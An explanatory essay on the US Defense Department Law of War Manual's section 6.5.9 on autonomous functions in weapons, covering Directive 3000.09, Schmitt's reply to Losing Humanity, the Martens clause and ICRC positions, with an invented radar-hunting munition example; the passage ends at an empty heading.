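# The US Defense Department's Law of War Manual on autonomous functions in weapon systems

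## What the Law of War Manual is and what authority it has

The Department of Defense Law of War Manual is the main legal guide to how American forces may fight. The department's General Counsel, its chief lawyer, issued it in June 2015. It is about 1,200 pages long and covers subjects from prisoners of war to cyber operations. The law of war is the body of international rules on how armed conflict is conducted; many governments and most humanitarian organizations call it international humanitarian law or the law of armed conflict. Section 6.5.9, a short passage in the chapter on weapons, deals with weapons that perform some of their functions without a person directing them. In it, the department takes the position that the law of war does not specifically prohibit autonomy in weapons, and that the people who use a weapon bear the legal duties in an attack.

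### Who wrote it, and for whom

The department's Law of War Working Group, a committee of military and civilian lawyers chaired by the General Counsel's office, wrote the manual. *Pentagon Releases Guidelines to Legal Warfare Principles* (Marshall 2015) reported that Stephen Preston, the General Counsel who released the first edition, described its readers as "operational lawyers and others at headquarters and in the field." The department also meant it for commanders, though lawyers probably get more out of it. In *Framing Thoughts on the DoD Law of War Manual and this Commentary*, the law professor Michael Newton counted 7,029 footnotes and complained that the sheer volume often hides the point that a lawyer or soldier at the tactical level needs. Readers have to follow cross-references through several sections to learn the department's view on any one question, and the manual has no index.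 Australia's 2006 manual, by contrast, sets out principles plainly for commanders.

The manual took almost three decades to produce. In the late 1980s, Army lawyers began to update the Army's previous manual, *The Law of Land Warfare*, which dated from 1956. They expected the United States to ratify the two Additional Protocols of 1977, treaties that supplement the Geneva Conventions and include detailed rules on attacks and civilians. The United States never ratified them, so the drafters had to work out which of those rules it accepted anyway. In the mid-1990s the project expanded from an Army manual to one for all the services. Hays Parks, an Army and later Pentagon lawyer, was the chief architect for about two decades. By Newton's account, the manual began as a side project, with a small group of lawyers writing the early drafts.

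The armed services agreed on a text by 2010. Revision and debate among government agencies took another five years, but Newton judges that they changed the chapter on weapons little. That chapter is 97 pages long, whereas the 1956 manual gave weapons a single page. The last part of Section 6.5.9, however, must have been written after 2010, because it describes a policy on autonomy that the department adopted in November 2012.

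### What legal weight it has

The Manual gives the Defense Department's view of the law of war, which, according to the preface, is not necessarily the view of the US government as a whole. The Manual also describes itself as "not a definitive explanation of all law of war issues." It is neither a treaty nor a statute. The binding rules come from the treaties that the United States has accepted and from customary international law, which arises from what states consistently do in the belief that the law requires it. If the department's lawyers have misread those sources, the Manual is wrong and the law is unchanged.

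Other authorities read the sources differently. Newton gives the example of wounded enemy soldiers. The department's lawyers hold that an attacker need not count harm to them when weighing the incidental harm an attack will cause, because soldiers have accepted the risks of the battlefield. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organization that promotes the law of war, published the opposite conclusion at almost the same time.

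The Manual has a good deal more force inside the department because of another document, Directive 2311.01. The directive sets up the department's law of war program, which covers training, legal advice to commanders, and the reporting and investigation of possible violations. It dates from 1974, and VanLandingham (2022), in *Directive 2311.01 on the Law of War Program (U.S. Dept. Defense)*, describes it as an immediate reaction to atrocities by American troops in Vietnam, including My Lai. The department reissued it in July 2020. In *Reissuance and Implementation of DoD Directive 2311.01, DoD Law of War Program*, Paul Ney (2020), then the General Counsel, told the heads of the department's components that under the directive the Manual serves as the authoritative statement on the law of war within the department.

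In practice, a military lawyer advising on a strike or a missile purchase starts from the Manual's interpretation of the law and would need a strong reason to depart from it. But the Manual does not create offenses. A soldier who commits a war crime is liable under the Uniform Code of Military Justice, the criminal law of the armed forces, and a soldier's everyday instructions come from orders and rules of engagement.

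The Manual also matters abroad, though less directly. Lawyers trying to show that a customary rule exists need evidence of what states do and what they believe the law to be, and they often look for it in military manuals. Newton notes that the ICRC's study of customary law rests in large part on such manuals. So when the Pentagon's lawyers write that no rule specially forbids autonomy in weapons, they describe the law and also add to the evidence of what it is. A major military power's recorded disagreement makes it harder to claim that a custom is universal, though one state's manual cannot settle the law for other states.

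### The editions

The department has published the Manual four times. After the first edition came out in June 2015, news organizations objected to the section on journalists. The department met with reporters and media groups, then substantially rewrote the section for the edition dated May 31, 2016, which came out that July. The Department of Defense's *DoD Announces Update to the DoD Law of War Manual* (2016) also mentioned "minor updates to other sections," without listing them.

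The next revision, dated December 13, 2016, dealt mostly with protecting civilians. Just Security's *Thoughts on Distinction and Proportionality in the December 2016 Revision* (2016) welcomed the greatly expanded section 5.11, which covers the precautions attackers must take and others that US forces often take voluntarily. The Express Tribune's *Pentagon updates war manual to better protect civilians* (2016) reported that the department added examples of precautions, including warnings and detailed estimates of likely casualties.

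The manual then went unchanged for more than six years, until July 2023. According to Just Security's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual*, the new edition revised section 5.4.3, on how attackers should assess information, and added section 5.5.3, on verifying that a target is military. The best-known change is a presumption that people and objects are protected from attack unless the available information indicates otherwise. In 2015 the department had flatly denied that customary law contained any presumption of civilian status, and the Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023) calls the departure from that position the most striking amendment. Lawfare traces the changes largely to criticism from legal experts and members of Congress.

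No update is known to have changed section 6.5.9. The department's announcements do not mention it, and the published commentaries on the revisions discuss other sections. This evidence is weaker than a line-by-line comparison of the four texts, and the unlisted "minor updates" of 2016 could include a small edit that nobody remarked on. But the department would probably not have described a change in its position on autonomous weapons as minor.

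The July 2023 edition appears to be the latest. In the accompanying release, the Department of Defense's *Defense Department Updates Its Law of War Manual*, officials promised to keep updating the manual, but there is no sign of a revision issued or announced in 2025 or 2026. The latest entries in the legal journal Just Security's running index of its articles on the subject, *Law of War Manual*, cover the wars of 2026 but don't mention a new edition.

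### The rules on attacks and on weapons

Section 6.5.9 presupposes a few older rules that apply to every attack, whatever the weapon. Suppose a commander wants to destroy an ammunition depot beside a block of flats.

The rule of distinction requires the commander to direct the attack only at combatants and military objectives, which here means the depot and not the flats. The blast may still kill residents, so the rule of proportionality also applies. It forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage that the commander expects to gain. The law gives no formula for weighing these two unlike things, so the comparison is a matter of judgment. The commander must also take feasible precautions, meaning practicable steps to reduce the risk to civilians, such as using a smaller bomb, giving a warning, or attacking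 when the residents are out.

These rules depend on what combatants expect before an attack. Ney summarizes the Manual in terms of expected harm and expected advantage, and says combatants should assess in good faith the information available to them. An attack is not unlawful merely because the bomb kills a family that nobody had reason to think was there, but it is unlawful if the commander expected excessive deaths, even if by luck nobody died.

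These rules cover conduct. Other rules cover the weapon itself, and much of the argument over autonomy depends on distinguishing between the two. A soldier who deliberately shoots a civilian with a rifle has used a lawful weapon unlawfully, which is not a reason to ban rifles. If a weapon is unlawful in itself, no soldier may use it against anyone, however carefully.

Either of two general prohibitions can put a weapon in that class. One covers weapons calculated to cause superfluous injury, meaning suffering beyond what any military purpose calls for. The other covers inherently indiscriminate weapons, which Ney defines as those "incapable of being used in accordance with the principles of distinction and proportionality." The word "incapable" makes this second prohibition narrow. A weapon that would be disastrous in a city is not inherently indiscriminate if it can be used lawfully against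 warships on the open sea, although using it in the city would still be a crime.

States can also ban a weapon by name, however accurate it is. The law forbids using a blinding laser, for example, even if a soldier aims it precisely at one enemy combatant. Ney's list of banned weapons includes poison, chemical and biological weapons, and weapons whose fragments do not show up on X-rays. Ney separately lists weapons that are subject to special rules on their use, such as incendiary weapons and many kinds of mines. Autonomous weapons are on neither list.

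Department policy has long required a lawyer to review whether acquiring a weapon is consistent with the law of war before the military acquires it. These distinctions therefore come up well before the weapon is used.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Governments have not agreed on an international definition of a lethal autonomous weapon system (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The US definition comes from the Department of Defense's policy on the subject, Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator." To engage a target is to attack it. The most important word is "select," because it means that after someone switches the system on, its software and sensors determine which particular object to strike.

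A semi-autonomous weapon may track a target, time the shot or steer toward the point of impact by itself, but it is designed to engage only the individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. A pilot who chooses an enemy aircraft and launches a homing missile at it is using a semi-autonomous weapon, even though nobody guides the missile after launch. The Council on Foreign Relations makes the same point about "fire-and-forget" bombs and about loitering munitions, which circle over an area until the right moment to hit a target that a person designated. Remote-controlled drones are not autonomous weapons under this definition either, because a person still selects the target even though no pilot is on board.

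In an operator-supervised system, a person watches the weapon and can stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. An example would be a shipboard gun that detects and shoots at incoming missiles while a sailor stands ready to halt it. The directive classes this gun as autonomous, even though the sailor can stop it, because it can select and engage targets without waiting for the sailor's approval.

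The 2012 version of the directive, which the Federation of American Scientists quoted at the time, used "human operator" where the current version uses "operator." *Exploring the 2023 U.S. Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* treats the deletion of "human" as one of the revision's main changes. Formally, it changes little, because the directive's glossary defines an operator as a person.

These definitions may change. On June 5, 2026, a presidential memorandum ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that, according to *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS. *Defining Autonomy* argues that the definition should also cover the "kill chain," the whole process from finding a target to hitting it. A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary about the risks of a hasty rewrite.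 In late July, Tan (2026) still called for an update, preferably a modest one, in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. The deadline passed in early September. It is unclear whether the department met it, and the January 2023 wording is the latest known.

### The four parts of section 6.5.9

Section 6.5.9 covers autonomy as a feature of weapons, so it applies to more than the systems that meet the definition in Directive 3000.09. The first part gives examples of weapons that have autonomous functions, and the second states that the law of war does not specifically prohibit or restrict the use of autonomy in weapons. The third part assigns the duties of distinction and proportionality to persons, not to the weapons themselves. The last part describes Directive 3000.09, a department policy that the department can rewrite without any change in the law of war.

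## The claim that the law of war has no special ban on autonomy

The Law of War Manual claims in section 6.5.9.2 that no rule specifically bans autonomy in weapons. The examples in section 6.5.9.1 support this claim by showing that armed forces have relied on autonomous functions for decades.

### Mines, Aegis and C-RAM

The department's lawyers regard mines as rudimentary autonomous weapons because a mine explodes when a person or vehicle touches it or comes near, without an operator choosing the moment. They also name two defensive systems, Aegis on ships and C-RAM (Counter-Rocket, Artillery, and Mortar) on land. Once someone has activated them, these systems can detect incoming fire and shoot at it faster than a crew could. Schmitt (2013), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, describes a similar naval gun. The crew programs in parameters such as speed and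 altitude, and the gun can automatically engage incoming missiles that fit them.

This is a broad use of the word "autonomous." The United States used it even more broadly in a working paper submitted to the Geneva talks in November 2017, the official text closest in wording to section 6.5.9. There the Department of Defense counts homing missiles as rudimentary autonomous weapons, although under Directive 3000.09 a missile that homes in on a target the pilot chose is only semi-autonomous. The broad usage provides many precedents, but some are weak. An enemy mortar shell in flight is always a military target, so experience with a gun that shoots down mortar shells is of little use to a lawyer assessing a drone that looks for enemy soldiers in a town.

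Mines, the oldest autonomous weapon on the department's list, are also an awkward precedent because most of the world's governments have agreed to ban anti-personnel mines. They joined the Ottawa Convention of 1997, which bans these weapons in large part because a mine cannot tell a soldier from a civilian. The United States never joined.

In section 6.5.9.2 the department adds that autonomy can help armed forces obey the law. Homing munitions are more likely to hit the military objective and less likely to hit nearby houses. Some munitions deactivate or destroy themselves after a set time so that they do not kill civilians who come across them later. In 2017 the department gave the example of a mortar attack on a base. A common response is to fire back at once at the place the shells came from, but if an automatic system shoots the shells down, the commander has more time to consider a precise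 response. The United States' 2018 working paper *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies* gives further examples from existing military practice. An article in War on the Rocks argues that AI could also make anti-vehicle mines less dangerous to civilians.

These examples show that autonomy does not always make a weapon worse for civilians, which is enough to support the legal claim. They are poor evidence about weapons that would choose human targets by themselves. In its 2017 paper, the department also warns against reading the benefits as creating a requirement to use "smart" weapons whenever they are available.

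### The reasoning behind section 6.5.9.2

The reasoning is that autonomy alone does not make a weapon unlawful, because no treaty or customary rule specifically bans autonomy in weapons, and the law of war permits weapons that it does not prohibit.

The evidence for the first premise is good. States have banned other weapons by treaty, and *Out of the loop*, which Schmitt wrote with Jeffrey Thurnher, cites the Ottawa Convention and the 2008 treaty on cluster munitions as examples. No comparable treaty exists for autonomous weapons. On customary law, *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict* compared the argument that a human must judge which targets to attack with what states do and say, and concluded that the law currently contains no such requirement. Supporters of a ban also write as though none exists yet. UNIDIR (2026), the United Nations' disarmament research institute,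 notes that the Secretary-General has called for a prohibition on lethal systems that function without human control or oversight and cannot comply with the law of war.

One reason for caution is that the department tends to read customary law narrowly. In *Weapons*, a commentary on this chapter of the Manual, Boothby and Heintschel von Heinegg (2018) point out that the chapter implies that no customary rule prohibits expanding bullets, although the ICRC's study of customary law lists one. So the Manual's omission of a ban does not prove that the law contains none. But the department and the ICRC are closer on autonomy. In *Autonomous weapon systems and international humanitarian law*, the ICRC argues that new rules are urgently needed and observes that states disagree about which limits already follow from the existing general rules. The ICRC thinks those rules already prohibit some autonomous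 weapons, but it does not claim that anyone has overlooked a specific ban.

The International Court of Justice's 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons supports the second premise. The court observed that states make weapons illegal by prohibiting them, and that a weapon is not illegal merely because no rule authorizes it. The Manual's definition of military necessity similarly justifies all measures needed to defeat the enemy quickly and efficiently "that are not prohibited by the law of war" (reprinted in *Read-Ahead Packet Law of Armed Conflict*, 2024, a set of course readings).

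However, "not prohibited" covers general prohibitions as well as specific ones. Ney repeats the old rule that states do not have an unlimited right to adopt means and methods of warfare. The department does not use the premise to mean that any weapon missing from the list of named bans is lawful, which would be false. It concludes only that autonomy alone does not make a weapon unlawful, and an autonomous weapon could still be unlawful under another rule.

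### The limits that still apply

Under Section 6.5.9.2, an autonomous weapon still must not be calculated to cause superfluous injury or be inherently indiscriminate. If it meets the definition of a mine in the CCW's amended protocol on mines, the rules on mines also apply to it.

Autonomy will rarely affect whether a weapon violates the ban on superfluous injury. As Schmitt explains, the ban concerns what a weapon does to the person it hits, and the wound is the same whether a human or a computer picked the target. An autonomous aircraft could still violate the ban if it carried, for instance, a bomb designed to leave fragments that surgeons cannot easily find. The aircraft and the bomb together would then be an unlawful system.

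A weapon can be inherently indiscriminate in either of two ways. Its users may be unable to aim it at a specific military objective, or they may be able to aim it accurately but unable to control what happens next. The standard example of uncontrollable effects is a disease that infects enemy soldiers and then spreads. Schmitt adds a modern one, an autonomous system that searches for computer networks shared by soldiers and civilians and attacks them with malware likely to spread through the civilian part. (He specifies elsewhere that the attack would have to cause injury or physical damage.)

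The mine rules apply to a munition placed on or near the ground and designed to explode because of the presence, proximity or contact of a person or vehicle. A device with advanced sensors can still meet that definition. If a weapon placed beside a road explodes when its software recognizes a truck, a lawyer would have to ask whether it is a mine and, if so, whether its users have recorded its position and taken feasible precautions to protect civilians.

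### How a weapons review works

The department applies these limits through legal reviews. Directive 5000.01, its policy on buying equipment, requires a review of every weapon it intends to acquire. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires its parties to review new weapons, but the United States is not a party and describes its own reviews as a best practice. Directive 3000.09 requires two reviews for certain autonomous systems, one before formal development and another before the military fields the weapon.

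Under section 6.2.2 of the Manual, the lawyer reviewing a weapon asks whether its intended use is calculated to cause superfluous injury, whether it is inherently indiscriminate, and whether it belongs to a class that the law specifically prohibits. If the weapon passes, the lawyer also checks for special restrictions on how troops may use it.

A drone might circle over a battlefield, look for tanks by their shape and heat, and dive on one when it finds it. No specific ban covers such a drone. Whether it causes superfluous injury depends on the warhead, and an ordinary anti-tank charge raises no difficulty. Nearly all of the legal review would concern whether the drone is an indiscriminate weapon. To judge that, the reviewer needs to know how often the software mistakes a bus or a tractor for a tank, and where the military plans to use the drone. A high error rate might be tolerable in an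 evacuated stretch of desert but not on a highway.

A favorable review doesn't authorize any particular attack. According to the Department of Defense, lawyers can't answer most targeting questions until they know the facts of a specific operation. Its 2017 paper acknowledges that autonomous weapons are unusual in this respect. If engineers program in advance how a weapon will behave in combat, lawyers can examine some targeting questions during development, and the engineers can build in measures to reduce civilian casualties. The same paper states that rigorous testing is required by Department policy, not by the law of war itself. Directive 3000.09, excerpted in the ICRC's *United States, Use of Autonomous Weapons*, provides for minimum thresholds of risk and reliability for autonomous functions.

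Reviews of this kind suit weapons that stay the same, such as a bomb that has barely changed since it passed in 2010. If engineers retrain the tank-hunting drone on new images after the review, or its software continues to learn in the field, its error rate may rise or fall from the one the lawyer relied on, and nobody will know until someone tests the drone again. At some point the changes amount to a new weapon that needs a new review. Many real updates fall somewhere between correcting a typo in the code, which clearly doesn't require a new review, and installing software for attacking people instead of tanks, which clearly does.

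Modifications by troops are even harder to catch, because a unit that loads new target profiles onto a drone may not tell a lawyer. Ney lists some practices that would help: using weapons in line with their design and doctrine, and not modifying them without authorization. But he adds that the law of war does not necessarily require these practices. A unit could also take an unmodified drone from the desert to a city, which would change the planned use on which the reviewing lawyer based the opinion.

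### *Losing Humanity* and Schmitt's reply

In November 2012, the advocacy organization Human Rights Watch and the International Human Rights Clinic at Harvard Law School published *Losing Humanity*, which called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. *Losing Humanity* argued that these weapons could not follow the legal rules of distinction, proportionality and military necessity. According to the report, a robot could not tell soldiers from civilians, especially in wars where fighters wear no uniforms, and it lacked the human qualities needed to judge a person's intentions. It would also lack the compassion that sometimes stops soldiers from killing civilians.

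Schmitt, a professor at the US Naval War College writing in a personal capacity, replied a few months later that the report confused unlawful weapons with unlawful uses of lawful weapons. He illustrates the difference with the Scud missiles that Iraq fired in the Gulf War of 1990–91. The Scud was too inaccurate to hit a particular military target in a city, so firing it at cities was plainly illegal. But Iraq could lawfully have fired it at troops in the open desert, so the missile itself was not illegal. He argues that an autonomous weapon that cannot distinguish civilians from combatants is not illegal in itself either, because it could attack a tank formation in a remote desert, where there are no civilians for it to confuse with soldiers.

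He also accuses Human Rights Watch of asking more of machines than of people. Enemies have disguised themselves as civilians for centuries, often successfully, and nobody concludes that rifles are indiscriminate. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes*, an Aegis cruiser, shot down an Iranian airliner because they believed it was descending to attack, although the ship's computers correctly showed it climbing. In 1994 American fighter pilots flew close to two US Army helicopters over Iraq, looked at them, and then shot them down. These cases show that terrible mistakes can happen even when a human makes the decision, but not that a machine deciding alone would have made fewer.

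Schmitt is right on the main legal point. A single realistic lawful use is enough to defeat the claim that *all* fully autonomous weapons are inherently indiscriminate. But his test, whether a weapon can be used discriminately "given its intended use," is stricter than the desert example suggests. Under this test, an anti-personnel robot designed for cities is unlawful in itself unless it can tell civilians from combatants. A cruder system meant for empty areas must have some limit, such as a maximum range or a programmed boundary, that keeps it away from civilians.

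The official American test can be read in two ways. The Department of Defense asks whether a weapon can comply with distinction and proportionality "under any set of circumstances and in particular the intended concept of employment." A robot built for street fighting that cannot recognize civilians would pass if any circumstances are enough, since an army could send it into a desert with no civilians, but it would fail if the intended use is decisive. The second reading is better because under the first, almost any weapon would pass and the words "in particular" would add nothing.

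One part of Schmitt's article is now dated. He called a ban premature because no fully autonomous weapons had "even left the drawing board." *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) reports broad use of increasingly autonomous systems in the war between Russia and Ukraine. It also considers a newer version of the objection, that unpredictable systems are inherently indiscriminate. Much like Schmitt, it replies that distinction governs how people use weapons. That answer works if the user can confine an unpredictable system to a place without civilians, but it is less convincing if nobody can predict where the system will go.

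The standard can also change. Schmitt notes that many of the bombs dropped from high altitude in the Second World War would count as indiscriminate today, because weapons have become much more accurate. Better autonomous weapons could make today's autonomous weapons unlawful, and perhaps some human-aimed ones too.

### The Martens clause

*Losing Humanity* also suggested that fully autonomous weapons might violate the Martens clause, named after Fyodor Martens, a Russian diplomat at the Hague peace conference of 1899. In cases that the written rules do not cover, the clause leaves civilians and combatants under the protection of principles of international law derived from established usage, "the laws of humanity, and the dictates of the public conscience."

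This argument appeals to critics because it starts from the department's own claim. If no specific rule covers autonomy, then autonomy seems to be the kind of gap the clause exists to fill. Critics add that letting a machine decide to kill a person offends both humanity and the public conscience.

The Manual accepts the clause but gives it a modest role. Section 2.1.2.2, which *Read-Ahead Packet Law of Armed Conflict* reprints, treats it as an example of a broader idea, that the principles of the law of war guide conduct when no specific rule applies. The department adds that states have since developed many specific rules, which has "lessened the need to rely solely on these principles." However, a footnote to that sentence gives the critics some support by quoting the scholar Robert Tucker, who wrote that the essential function of general principles is to guide decisions on the legal status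 of weapons when no more specific rule applies.

So the department cannot dismiss the clause just by pointing out that the law has more rules now than it did in 1899. It also needs to show that those rules deal adequately with autonomy. The department believes they do, and in 2017 it called the law of war a "robust and appropriate framework" for regulating all weapons. But the two sides' original disagreement is about whether the rules are adequate.

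The department and its critics also mean different things by humanity. In the Manual, humanity is the counterpart of military necessity and forbids actions that are unnecessary for defeating the enemy. By this definition, an autonomous weapon that helps win battles without adding needless suffering does not violate humanity. Critics mean something closer to compassion, or respect for the person the weapon is about to kill. The department's summary of the Martens Clause omits public conscience. If public conscience has legal force of its own, the clause does not settle whether to look for it in opinion polls, United Nations resolutions or the practice of governments.

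In the 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the judges said that the Martens clause had proved an effective means of addressing the rapid evolution of military technology, yet they found no comprehensive prohibition of nuclear weapons in treaty or custom. If the clause did not outlaw nuclear weapons, it probably does not outlaw autonomous ones without help from another rule. Human Rights Watch wrote only that such weapons "might contravene" the clause. Critics have a stronger case when they cite humanity and public conscience as reasons for states to adopt a ban than as proof that one already exists.

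## The claim that legal duties fall on people, not weapons

In section 6.5.9.3 of the Manual, the department's lawyers take the view that the rules on attacks bind persons, and that an object cannot owe anyone a duty. On this view, a robot does not have to follow the rules of distinction and proportionality, which *Losing Humanity* argued it could not do. A weapon need not determine whether its target is a military objective or whether the harm to civilians will be excessive, even if its software selects the target and fires. The person using the weapon must comply with the law and not use it if they expect excessive harm to civilians.

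The Law of War Manual adds that feasible precautions may matter more as autonomous functions become more sophisticated. Someone might have to monitor the weapon while it operates, for example, or engineers might have to make it deactivate automatically after a certain time.

The Department of Defense repeated this reasoning in its 2017 paper for the Geneva talks. The paper places the obligations on states and other parties to a conflict, while individuals ensure compliance "commensurate with their role." Dividing the work by role is more realistic, because many people contribute to a modern attack. In *Implementing International Humanitarian Law in the Use of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2019), the United States gives the example of warning civilians, where a senior commander may decide whether a warning is feasible and another unit may deliver it. The negotiators of Additional Protocol I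 argued over the same problem in the 1970s. As Eric Talbot Jensen recounts in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, the Swiss delegation complained that the phrase "those who plan or decide upon an attack" could burden junior soldiers with their superiors' responsibilities. Most delegations still wanted the broad phrase, because a junior officer in close combat may have to make very serious decisions about civilians.

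Few people would dispute that a missile has no legal duties, but it is harder to say how much a person must know about a strike before launching a weapon that will select its target later. The United States distinguishes three uses of autonomy in its 2019 paper. In the first, an operator chooses a particular target, such as a missile battery, and fires a weapon that homes in on it. The legal analysis is then almost the same as for an unguided weapon. In the second, software assesses a possible target and leaves the decision to a person. In the third, a commander activates a weapon against targets that nobody has identified yet, such as rockets that the enemy might fire at a base. The United States maintains that this third use can also be lawful if the commander intends to attack only military objectives and the weapon is reliable enough.

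### Directive 3000.09 and human judgment

Section 6.5.9.4 describes Directive 3000.09, which requires engineers to design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." Under the directive, testing must provide confidence that the weapon will work against an enemy trying to defeat it. The weapon must complete its engagements within the time and area the commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or get further input from an operator. Operators need controls they can understand and a clear procedure for switching functions off. The directive does not apply to mines.

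The directive requires two reviews for many autonomous weapons, and two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the weapon at each review. Supervised systems that defend bases or ships against incoming missiles are exempt. A weapon that flies out to search for enemy radars on its own would generally need approval, unless an earlier approval covered it.

The term "appropriate" is flexible. A congressional primer that the ICRC reprints quotes a 2018 government paper's statement that no single level of human judgment suits every weapon and situation. The primer adds that people can exercise judgment by deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, without controlling it manually or approving each shot. In *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), the United States acknowledges that it deliberately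 chose a standard that permits weapons programmed to make "decisions" about targeting.

The United States regards this standard as policy, not as a rule of international law. *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict* quotes a 2019 speech in which Ney said that law of war treaties do not seek to enhance human control as such. He considered human control a useful means of complying with distinction, proportionality and precautions, but not "an end in itself." The directive also requires commanders and operators to follow the law of war, which would bind them even without the directive.

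### An example: munitions that search for radars

This example and its numbers are invented. A commander wants to send aircraft through an area that the enemy defends with surface-to-air missiles. Drones have just photographed three mobile air-defense radars inside a square 10 kilometers on each side. The commander plans to launch four loitering munitions that will search the square for 60 minutes, compare any radar signals they detect with a library of military signatures, and dive on a match. A village of 400 people lies inside the square, well away from the three radars. A civilian air traffic radar with six technicians stands 2 kilometers beyond the eastern edge. In tests, a munition that came across this model of civilian radar attacked it 2 percent of the time.

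Under distinction, the commander must direct the attack only at the military radars and have good reason to think that the munitions will hit only those. The commander therefore needs to know which signals trigger an attack, how accurately the munitions navigate, and what they do if the enemy jams their navigation. The civilian radar is still safe if the munitions drift by 200 meters, but it may not be if they drift by 3 kilometers.

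On proportionality, the ICRC discusses a very similar attack and accepts that the military advantage may include what each radar strike contributes to the wider air attack. Expected harm depends partly on whether the enemy can move. Suppose a crew needs 90 minutes to pack up a radar, drive it somewhere else and switch it on again. None of the three radars can then be transmitting from the village during the 60-minute search, so the risk to the villagers is low. (The drones may have missed a fourth radar, so the commander should also ask how thoroughly they searched the village.)

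As precautions, the commander could make the area around the civilian radar off-limits to the munitions, have an operator monitor them and call off a bad attack, and set them to disarm after an hour. Warning the villagers might not be feasible, because it could also alert the radar crews. The commander should also consider whether aiming an ordinary missile at each of the photographed radars would work with less risk to civilians.

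If the search lasts 120 minutes instead of 60, an enemy radar could be transmitting from the middle of the village during the last half hour. The radar would still be a military objective, but a strike on it could kill many civilians, and the commander's estimate of the harm would be out of date. The commander would need new photographs partway through, or an operator who could see the village and stop the attack.

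If the commander instead doubles the area by extending the square 10 kilometers to the east, the search area will include the civilian radar. If each munition comes across the radar once and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one attacks it is 1 − 0.98⁴, or about 8 percent. If an attack would kill all six technicians, the expected loss is about half a life. But munitions running the same software would probably make the same mistakes. If all four always erred together, the chance of an attack would be only 2 percent, but all four would hit the radar. If the commander doubled both the area and the time, each munition might pass the radar twice, which would raise the chance of an attack to about 15 percent if the errors were independent.

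No legal rule determines whether 8 percent is too high. But if an off-limits zone would remove most of the risk with little loss of military advantage, the commander must use one, even if the attack would be proportionate without it.

### The presumption of civilian status

Since July 2023 the Manual has presumed that people and objects are protected from attack unless the available information indicates otherwise. Just Security had warned in 2016 that commanders who took the old text at face value might be less discriminating when unsure what they were attacking.

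The presumption does not require certainty. Kobi Leins and Helen Durham, writing for the Lieber Institute, note that the updated Manual also stresses that the law does not stop commanders from making timely decisions. The software's assessment is one piece of information, and a person who relies on automated target identification has to judge how much weight to give it.

In its 2019 paper, the United States said that whether an operator can reasonably rely on an automated assessment depends on how often the system mistakes civilian objects for military ones, what other information the operator has, and how urgent the decision is. In combat, an operator might reasonably trust a system with very few false positives if intelligence reports pointed to the same threat. If the system was often wrong, other evidence contradicted it, and there was time to check, the operator should look for more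 information before striking.

Software with a low false positive rate can still flag more civilian objects than military ones. If a district has 1,000 civilian trucks and 10 military ones, software that flags 90 percent of the military trucks and 2 percent of the civilian ones will flag 9 military trucks and 20 civilian ones, so about two thirds of the flagged trucks will be civilian. An operator who attacked every flagged truck because the software rarely misidentifies a civilian one would not be applying the presumption.

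With the radar-hunting munitions, nobody sees an assessment before the strike, so the commander has to deal with the presumption before launch by having good enough information about everything in the area that might trigger an attack. The protection the presumption gives depends on that information, some of which may come from private companies. Leins and Durham ask who is responsible for the accuracy of commercial satellite data, and whether commanders can be expected to know how to question it or notice tampering.

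### The Red Cross's tighter limits

The ICRC agrees with the department that legal duties fall on people, but it draws much stricter conclusions. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and IHL* (October 2025, reissued March 2026), it reasons that users of an autonomous weapon do not know exactly what it will strike, or when or where. They must therefore assess in advance every strike that could occur wherever and whenever the weapon is active, allowing for reasonably foreseeable changes. The ICRC concludes that they can do this only if they strictly limit the targets, area and duration.

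The ICRC would allow autonomous weapons to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. Other objects are military only while the enemy uses them in a certain way. A utility truck carrying soldiers may look just like one carrying fleeing civilians. It is even harder to judge whether an attack on a person is lawful. To a sensor, a soldier laying down a rifle to surrender may look much like one about to raise it and fire, and a wounded soldier may become protected from attack within seconds.

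The two sides also disagree about when an attack begins. The ICRC says it begins when a person activates the weapon, because nobody makes a further targeting decision. The United States says activation alone might not be an attack. If the ICRC is right, commanders must complete their legal assessment before they activate the weapon, although they must still cancel the attack if they learn it would be unlawful.

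In the radar example, the ICRC would be most concerned about the larger search area. It considers an attack indiscriminate if the user activates a weapon where civilian vehicles could reasonably be expected to trigger strikes, and the same would apply to a civilian radar. An 8 percent chance may or may not count as reasonably expected, but if it does, the attack is unlawful however great the military advantage. Under the US approach, a commander whose munitions were reliable enough to satisfy distinction would weigh that 8 percent chance under proportionality, and an important enough raid could justify it.

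The ICRC adds that a commander cannot skip a precaution just because the chosen weapon makes it impossible. If a slower weapon would let an operator intervene before civilians die, the commander may have to use it. The United States replies that using an autonomous weapon can be a precaution, for example when it is more discriminate than a minefield or an artillery barrage. These positions are compatible because the safer weapon varies by case.

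The ICRC's demand for advance assessment follows fairly naturally from the claim that people hold the duties. Its proposed ban on using these weapons anywhere civilians are present, which it recommends for a new treaty, does not follow as naturally. The ban would rule out even the original 60-minute search, because of the village, although that search may well be lawful today.

### Whether a human must judge each target

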